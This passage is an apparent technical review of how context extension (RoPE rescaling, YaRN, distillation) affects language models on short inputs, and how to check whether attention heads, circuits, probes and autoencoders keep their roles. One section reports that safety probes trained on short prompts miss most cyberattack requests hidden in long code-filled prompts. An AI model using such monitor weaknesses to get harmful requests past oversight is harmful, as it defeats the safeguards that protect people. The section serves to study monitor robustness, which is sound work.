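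The size of the base change doesn't explain why Dong and colleagues found clear drift and Zhong and colleagues found almost none. Zhong and colleagues raised the base from 10,000 to 1 million, a factor of 100. Dong and colleagues raised it by factors of 40, 200 and 560, and saw drift at all three. The factor is also a poor measure of how much the angles change, because a model that starts with a smaller base has faster-rotating pairs. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, Zhong and colleagues' change alters the angle of pair 32 by 9 radians, while the change to a base of 100 million in Llama 3 alters it by only 1.3. Unless the table comes from a base smaller than 1 million, the model whose angles changed more had the smaller reported change in attention.

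The averaging is a better explanation. Zhong and colleagues compared the means of 10,240 attention distributions, equivalent to 10 texts in a model with 1,024 heads. A content head might attend to the right name in each text before scaling and to a wrong name afterwards. Because the names appear in different places in each text, the head's mean attention could be a similar, fairly flat curve both times, and the error would not show up in the comparison. Shifts in different heads can also cancel out.

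Dong and colleagues compared each head on each text before averaging, so opposite shifts could not cancel. But their average can still hide a large change in a few heads. For example, the 20 retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues masked in an extended Llama 2 are only 2 percent of its heads. Neither study reports the change separately for previous-token, induction or retrieval heads.

Scores on short tasks also suggest that YaRN and larger bases affect how models handle short inputs. *LongRoPE2* (2025) compares ways of extending Llama 3 8B to 128K, all with the same training on 10 billion tokens. The original model averaged 56.5 on five short benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for the version with a larger base and 52.1 for the YaRN version. Training may have caused part of both losses, but the gap between the two extended versions must come from how they were scaled. YaRN's temperature may have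 contributed to that gap.

### Scaling that is always on

In some models, the rotation on short inputs depends on the type of scaling used. Static scaling applies the same rescaled frequencies to every input, including short ones. Length-dependent scaling, like that of the first Qwen 7B, does not change the model's behaviour on short inputs unless developers have also retrained the weights.

Static scaling is common in practice. Alibaba's Qwen team notes in its Qwen3 documentation that vLLM, a program for running language models, keeps YaRN's scaling factor constant whatever the input length, which may affect performance on shorter texts. A later Qwen model has a native window of 262,144 tokens, which YaRN extends to about 1,010,000. vLLM's guide to running that model, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, recommends leaving YaRN off except for long prompts. Two operators can therefore run the same weights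 with different rotations, and a finding about heads from one set-up may not hold in the other.

Hugging Face's Transformers library also supports length-dependent scaling. The types listed in *Utilities for Rotary Embedding* include dynamic scaling and "longrope", which has one list of scaling factors for short inputs and another for long inputs. According to a comment in the code file *modeling rope utils*, the long factors apply only when the input is longer than the original training length. But short inputs get the original rotation only if all the short factors are 1.

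Whether the rotation changes depends on the length of the whole input, not the distance between two tokens. Once a conversation passes the limit, the rotation changes even for the first few hundred tokens. This is awkward for vLLM, which stores keys after rotating them. According to a thread on its forum, *Issue with DynamicYaRN and Key-Value Cache Reuse in vLLM*, vLLM would have to store unrotated keys and rotate them at every step, which it has no built-in support for.

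Retrained weights complicate matters further. Switching YaRN off in Olmo 3 would not bring back the model from before extension, because the weights have adapted to it. On the other hand, YaRN changes the angles in only a quarter of the 7B version's layers, since 24 of the 32 use sliding windows, as *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) explains. *LongRoPE2* combines retrained weights with length-dependent rotation. These cases differ in what they change on a short input:

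| Set-up | Rotation on short inputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with YaRN off | unchanged | unchanged |
| Qwen3 with YaRN on in vLLM | rescaled | unchanged |
| *LongRoPE2* | unchanged | retrained |
| Olmo 3 | rescaled in full-attention layers | retrained |

For Qwen3, "unchanged" means the same as in the released model. Its developers had already trained that model on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, so head roles found earlier in its training would need a separate check.

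### Early recovery, then forgetting

Performance on short tasks can recover early in extension training and then decline. Dong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B at intervals while they trained it on 32K sequences with a base of 20 million. Scores on four short benchmarks usually recovered within 32 steps, or about 65 million tokens, and then slowly fell. The model apparently adapts to the new rotation quickly and then gradually forgets skills it doesn't need for the long documents.

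Two other versions, both with a base of 50 million and a 32K window, fit this account. Dong and colleagues extended one directly to 32K, and it scored 62.0 on MMLU after 256 million tokens of training. They extended the other to 16K first, and it scored 60.7 after twice as much training in total.

A lower score can come from parts of the model other than the attention heads. The average on two coding benchmarks was 41.2 before extension. It fell to 29.3 when Dong and colleagues trained the full model, but only to 39.2 when they trained just the attention blocks. Attention-only training also gave a better score on RULER, 85.9 against 82.8. Most of the lost coding ability therefore seems to depend on changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Those layers also affect the input to later heads, so the heads may still have behaved differently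 on code.

### Replaying short text

The simplest remedy is to keep some short text in the training data. Dong and colleagues replaced half of the long text with sequences of 8K tokens and compared the results after 1 billion tokens. Besides MMLU, the benchmarks cover general knowledge (TriviaQA), everyday physics (PIQA) and programming (HumanEval):

| Benchmark | Original | Long text only | Half long, half short |
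|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.8 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.4 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| PIQA | 78.0 | 74.1 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 14.0 | 16.5 |

Replay restored the PIQA score completely but recovered less than a fifth of the losses on MMLU and HumanEval. Losses despite replay also occur in larger projects. *Olmo 3* reports that the 7B model's average on maths benchmarks fell from 59.8 to 54.4 during extension, and the 32B model's from 69.7 to 61.4, although short text made up two thirds of the data. MMLU scores hardly changed in either model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a second extension stage, also at 64K, that uses 37 billion tokens to recover maths, code and reasoning skills that can decline in the first.

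Training on mixed lengths can also sharply lower scores on short inputs. In another run, Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 on a mixture that included many 1,024-token sequences. Its scores on two reading tests fell, from 72.1 to 0.9 on SQuADv2 and from 53.2 to 0.2 on DROP. Its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, stayed at 82.6. The model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form, because a loss of reading ability should have lowered its BoolQ score too.

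### Training towards the original model

*LongRoPE2* trains one set of weights with the original rotation on short sequences and the rescaled rotation on long ones. On GSM8K, a school maths test, Phi3-mini scored 78.5 before its window was extended from 2K to 128K. It scored 64.7 after training with the rescaled rotation throughout, and 73.6 with the mixed method. For Llama 3 8B, the three scores were 54.1, 48.4 and 50.8. The mixed method also raised both models' RULER scores at 128K by about 2 to 3 points.

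The mixed method leaves the rotation on short inputs unchanged, so the remaining loss must come from the retrained weights. In Phi3-mini, this remaining loss is about a third of the loss under ordinary training. A head in such a model keeps its original response to distance on short inputs, but its weights and inputs may have changed.

*LongReD* uses restoration distillation, which trains the extended model to reproduce the original model's hidden states on texts of 1,024 tokens. It does this only in the last layer and the few layers where extension changed attention most. A second objective gives the extended model short texts with gaps in the position numbers, so that some tokens appear far apart, and trains its final output to match the original model's output with normal numbering. The training also includes ordinary training on long text.

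The table shows the average over 17 short benchmarks, followed by RULER. Dong and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the gaps, and each row gives the one with the better overall average:

| Model and new window | Short: original | Short: long text only | Short: distillation | RULER: long text only | RULER: distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 32K | 55.2 | 51.0 | 54.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
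| Llama 3 8B, 128K | 55.2 | 50.1 | 53.9 | 69.7 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 128K | 51.1 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 44.6 | 53.6 |

At 32K, the distilled Llama kept 99.4 percent of its original short-task average, compared with 92.5 percent after training on long text alone. The run that did badly on the two reading tests used the same data mixture without distillation, so the improvement over that run comes from the distillation objectives. Dong and colleagues measured the distilled models' benchmark scores but not the roles of their heads. Matching hidden states limits how much the combined output of a layer's heads can change, but one head could still take over another's function.

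Making the match stricter reduced long-context performance. When Dong and colleagues distilled all the layers instead of six, the 32K model's RULER score fell from 85.0 to 81.5. When they kept six layers but lengthened the distillation texts from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, it fell to 75.5, while short-task scores stayed about the same. They found that the longer texts made the position information in the hidden states change abruptly at the edge of the old window. A model that closely reproduces its old behaviour up to 8,192 tokens may therefore have more trouble connecting that text to what follows.

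## Checking a short-context finding on the extended model

Benchmark scores and hidden states show that extended models drift on short inputs, but not whether a particular head kept its role. To find out, researchers have to measure the same head before and after extension, and the result can depend on how they measure it.

### Two detectors, two lists of heads

In OLMo-2, fewer than half of the heads selected by Bayram's main test for retrieval heads or by a stricter copy score were selected by both. The copy score measures attention from the tokens of a supplied correct answer back to the needle. The overlap was even lower in Qwen2.5-7B, at 22 percent (14 percent in a second comparison), and in Mistral-7B, at 36 percent.

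If two lists are equally long, a figure of 22 percent means each shares 36 percent of its heads with the other. If someone used one method on the original Qwen and the other on an extended version, extension would appear to have replaced nearly two thirds of the retrieval heads, even if it had changed nothing.

Smaller differences in set-up also affect which heads are found. Bayram found 42, 36 and 33 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B in three runs that differed only in their random seed. For OLMo-2, the lists found with 8-bit and 16-bit weights shared 86 of 91 heads. Bayram warns that the counts also depend on text length, though OLMo-2's count was almost the same at 2,048 tokens (87) as at 4,096 (about 84). Both lengths are short compared with most extended windows.

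Ablation can show whether a list has missed important heads. Bayram zeroed the slow dimensions in half of the heads on each of Mistral's lists. With the main method's list, needle accuracy fell by only 0.21, and zeroing the same dimensions in control heads, which were supposedly unrelated, left it at 0.59. With the copy-score list, accuracy fell by 1.0, and ablating the control heads had no effect. The main method had probably missed heads that matter for Mistral's accuracy, some of which were among the controls. In Qwen, ablating heads from either list almost eliminated needle accuracy, although the lists shared few heads, so both lists are probably incomplete. These comparisons used one random seed.

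### Ablating too few heads

The ablation of slow dimensions that barely affected Mistral-7B when it covered too few heads gave the same false impression in Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how far accuracy fell from 1.00 as Bayram zeroed the slowest eighth of the dimensions in more of each model's retrieval heads:

| Share of retrieval heads | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | 0.045 | 0.005 |
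| 50% (Qwen) or 62% (Mistral) | 0.585 | 0.225 |
| 100% | 0.975 | 0.69 |

Ablating the same heads in an original and an extended model could give a misleading comparison if extension training adds retrieval heads. If 30 heads are 60 percent of the retrieval heads before extension and training doubles the total, the same 30 are only 30 percent afterwards. Ablating them might then have almost no effect, even though each one works exactly as before.

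Accuracy is usually too coarse to measure the effect of changing a single head. When Bayram zeroed 16 dimensions in one OLMo-2 head at a time, accuracy stayed at 1.00 for each of the 30 strongest heads. The probability the model assigns to the right answer is a better measure because it can fall long before the answer changes.

Removing every head on a list can also give an ambiguous result. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing all 58 detected retrieval heads lowered accuracy only to 0.58, while removing 58 random heads had no effect. Either the detector missed some retrieval heads or other heads could partly replace the ones removed.

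### A test for one head

Suppose researchers have found, on short inputs, that head H copies names from earlier text. The steps below would test whether it still does so in the extended model. Nobody appears to have published the full set of these measurements for a model before and after context extension.

1. **Write prompts that require copying a name.** An early sentence might be "Priya has the red key", and the prompt might end with "The red key belongs to". The changed word order matters because an induction head could otherwise succeed by matching a repeated phrase. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, reordered their test sentences for this reason. The names should be random, so that the model can't answer from memory.

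2. **Score H in both models on identical short inputs.** On prompts of about 400 tokens, record how often H's strongest attention falls on the right name, how much weight the name gets, and how much H's output raises the model's score for that name. Run the extended model with the rotation that its users will have. A third run, with the original weights and the new rotation, would separate the effect of rescaling from that of training.

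3. **Repeat the test at increasing lengths.** First keep the name at a fixed distance from the question and add text before it, then increase the distance. Both models can be compared up to the native window. Beyond it the original breaks down, so the comparison has to be between the extended model's results at different lengths.

4. **Rank H against all the other heads at each length.** Score each model twice, on different prompts, to see how much the ranks vary by chance.

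5. **Ablate H and compare it with random heads.** Replace H's output with its average over many prompts and measure the change in the right name's probability. The controls should come from the same layer and score low on more than one detector. Then ablate H together with other name-copying heads, in growing groups, until the group includes all of them.

6. **Look for heads that now share the work.** Ablate every head in turn, in both models, and compare the results. Then ablate the original name-copying heads, the newly important ones, and both groups together. If removing either group alone does little but removing both ruins performance, each group can do the other's job.

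Using the same prompts in every condition reduces the number of prompts needed. In one of Bayram's OLMo-2 tests, zeroing slow dimensions and zeroing fast ones gave different results on only 23 of 200 prompts, and in all 23 the model failed only when the slow dimensions were zeroed. If zeroing the slow dimensions and zeroing the fast ones were equally harmful, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 4 million tests.

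*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) uses a map like the one in step 6 to compare two arithmetic tasks in a small model. It records how much accuracy drops when each of 36 heads is ablated, then averages the absolute differences between the two tasks' maps. In a larger model, that average would hide a large change in a single head, so the maps need to be compared head by head. If the drop from ablating H shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 in a model with 1,024 heads, the average would change by only about 0.0004.

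H's output gives an estimate of its share of the work. If all the heads together raise the model's score for the right name by 10 points and H contributes 2 of them, its share is 20 percent. The estimate counts only direct contributions, so it would miss a head that works by passing information to later heads.

The possible results correspond to the four senses of keeping a function. "Same" means that the difference is no larger than the difference between two scorings of one model:

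| Result | Attention pattern | Rank | Effect of ablating H | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | same | same | same | same |
| Strengthened | more weight on the right name | same or higher | same or larger | same or larger |
| Shared | same or more weight | same or lower | often smaller | smaller |
| Lost | no preference for the right name | among ordinary heads | no larger than for random heads | near zero |

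A real head may not fit one row. The rising retrieval scores that Liang and colleagues measured suggest strengthening in the first column, but the third column is unknown without ablations. The retrieval heads that Ye and colleagues studied fit none of the rows, because they weakened on longer inputs without losing their role. H could also be preserved at 400 tokens and lost at 100,000, so any result needs to be reported with the lengths at which it holds.

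### Reusing a circuit after fine-tuning

A circuit is a set of heads and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Researchers have tested whether circuits survive ordinary fine-tuning, and they could use the same methods to study context extension.

Prakash and colleagues studied a puzzle in which seven boxes each contain an object and the model has to name the object in one box. In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 heads. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing every other head's output with its average and leaving the feed-forward layers alone. The table gives accuracies in percent:

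| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0 or 1 percent. The old circuit therefore still worked in every version, and in the arithmetic models it scored higher than the whole original model. But when Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained all or nearly all of the original heads. By the definitions above, the role was preserved and strengthened, but also shared with many more heads.

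They also introduced the cross-model patching that Zhao and colleagues later used on extended models. When they took the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name in a fine-tuned model and copied them into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level.

Later studies found larger changes. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic tasks that their models did badly before fine-tuning. The connections in the circuits changed two to three times as fast as the heads and other components. Part of that gap comes from the method, which counts a head as part of a circuit as long as any of its connections is. Their set-up is still closer to context extension than the box puzzle is, because a model asked to read far beyond its native window also fails at first.

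Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied reasoning models in *Thinking Sparks!* and found that about two thirds of the heads in the original circuits stayed active after distillation (training on a stronger model's answers), while many new heads were added. However, they built each model's circuit from that model's own style of answer, so some of the new heads may reflect differences in the text rather than in the weights.

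The ablations are inconclusive. Removing 5 to 10 of the new heads from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME maths competition from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem out of 30. The same kind of ablation raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent.

### When similar circuits behave differently

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman's *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest warning against relying on overlap. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. For each model, they formed a circuit from the 5 percent of connections that mattered most and measured how much of the anchor's effect on the answer it accounted for.

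The circuits of the original and instruction-tuned models shared 64 to 66 percent of their connections. With low anchors, Qwen2.5-7B's own circuit accounted for 92 percent of the effect, but the circuit from its instruction-tuned version accounted for only 29 percent. Within one model, the circuits for low and high anchors overlapped only slightly more, at 66 to 71 percent, but were almost interchangeable. We therefore can't tell from an overlap of about two thirds whether one circuit can replace another.

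Circuits often transferred well between the original and instruction-tuned models with high anchors, so the failure was not general. With low anchors, the share fell from 41 to 17 percent in the instruction-tuned Llama, but even that model's own circuit accounted for less than half of the effect.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) offers a sensible rule for such cases, although it compares versions of a task, not versions of a model. It treats two mechanisms as distinct only if neither circuit works in the other's place. To check this, it tests each transferred circuit against the one found directly on the target, using the same examples. For context extension, this would mean testing the original circuit in the extended model and the extended model's circuit in the original, on texts short enough for both models.

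Nobody appears to have published such a test. The fine-tuning results may not apply to context extension, because it usually changes the rotation and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. That change could disrupt the box-puzzle circuit, since many of its heads pass on the position of the correct object.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also build tools that read a model's hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Both depend on the hidden states they were trained on, which the model's attention heads help produce.

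Probes can fail on long inputs even if the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in long prompts full of code. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each probe missed:

| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
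| Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Attention over tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Highest average in any 10-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 |

The last probe was also trained only on short prompts, so the hidden states still contained a usable signal. The first probe failed because averaging diluted that signal. A 500-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up 1/1,800 of the average. A probe's failure on an extended model's long inputs is therefore not evidence that extension changed the model. Testing the probe on short inputs in both models would distinguish dilution from a change in the model.

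Sparse autoencoders seem to be less affected by moderately longer text. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 of them on Llama 3.1 8B with texts of up to 1,024 tokens. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The documents came from a different source, which may account for some of the increase. Llama 3.1 supports 128K tokens, so the test covered only a small part of its window.

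The autoencoders also worked on the instruction-tuned version of the model, except at the last layer. A Gemma 2 autoencoder gave a similar result in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). Replacing hidden states with its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the original 2-billion-parameter model and by 0.886 in the chat version, on the same kind of text. But increases this large more than double perplexity, so the reconstructions were rough in both models. The small difference between the two increases is weak evidence about individual features.

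None of these studies applies a probe or autoencoder trained on a model to its context-extended version, and there seems to be no published test that does. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a method that would suit such a test. It freezes an autoencoder trained on the starting model and uses it to measure how much each feature's value changes during further training, although its purpose is to limit changes while a model learns a series of tasks.

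To apply this method to context extension, researchers would run both models on the same short texts and identify the features that changed most. They would also need to track reconstruction error, because the autoencoder's frozen dictionary has no features for directions that are new in the extended model. If the error rose sharply on these texts, they would need to retrain the autoencoder before using it to interpret the extended model's heads.
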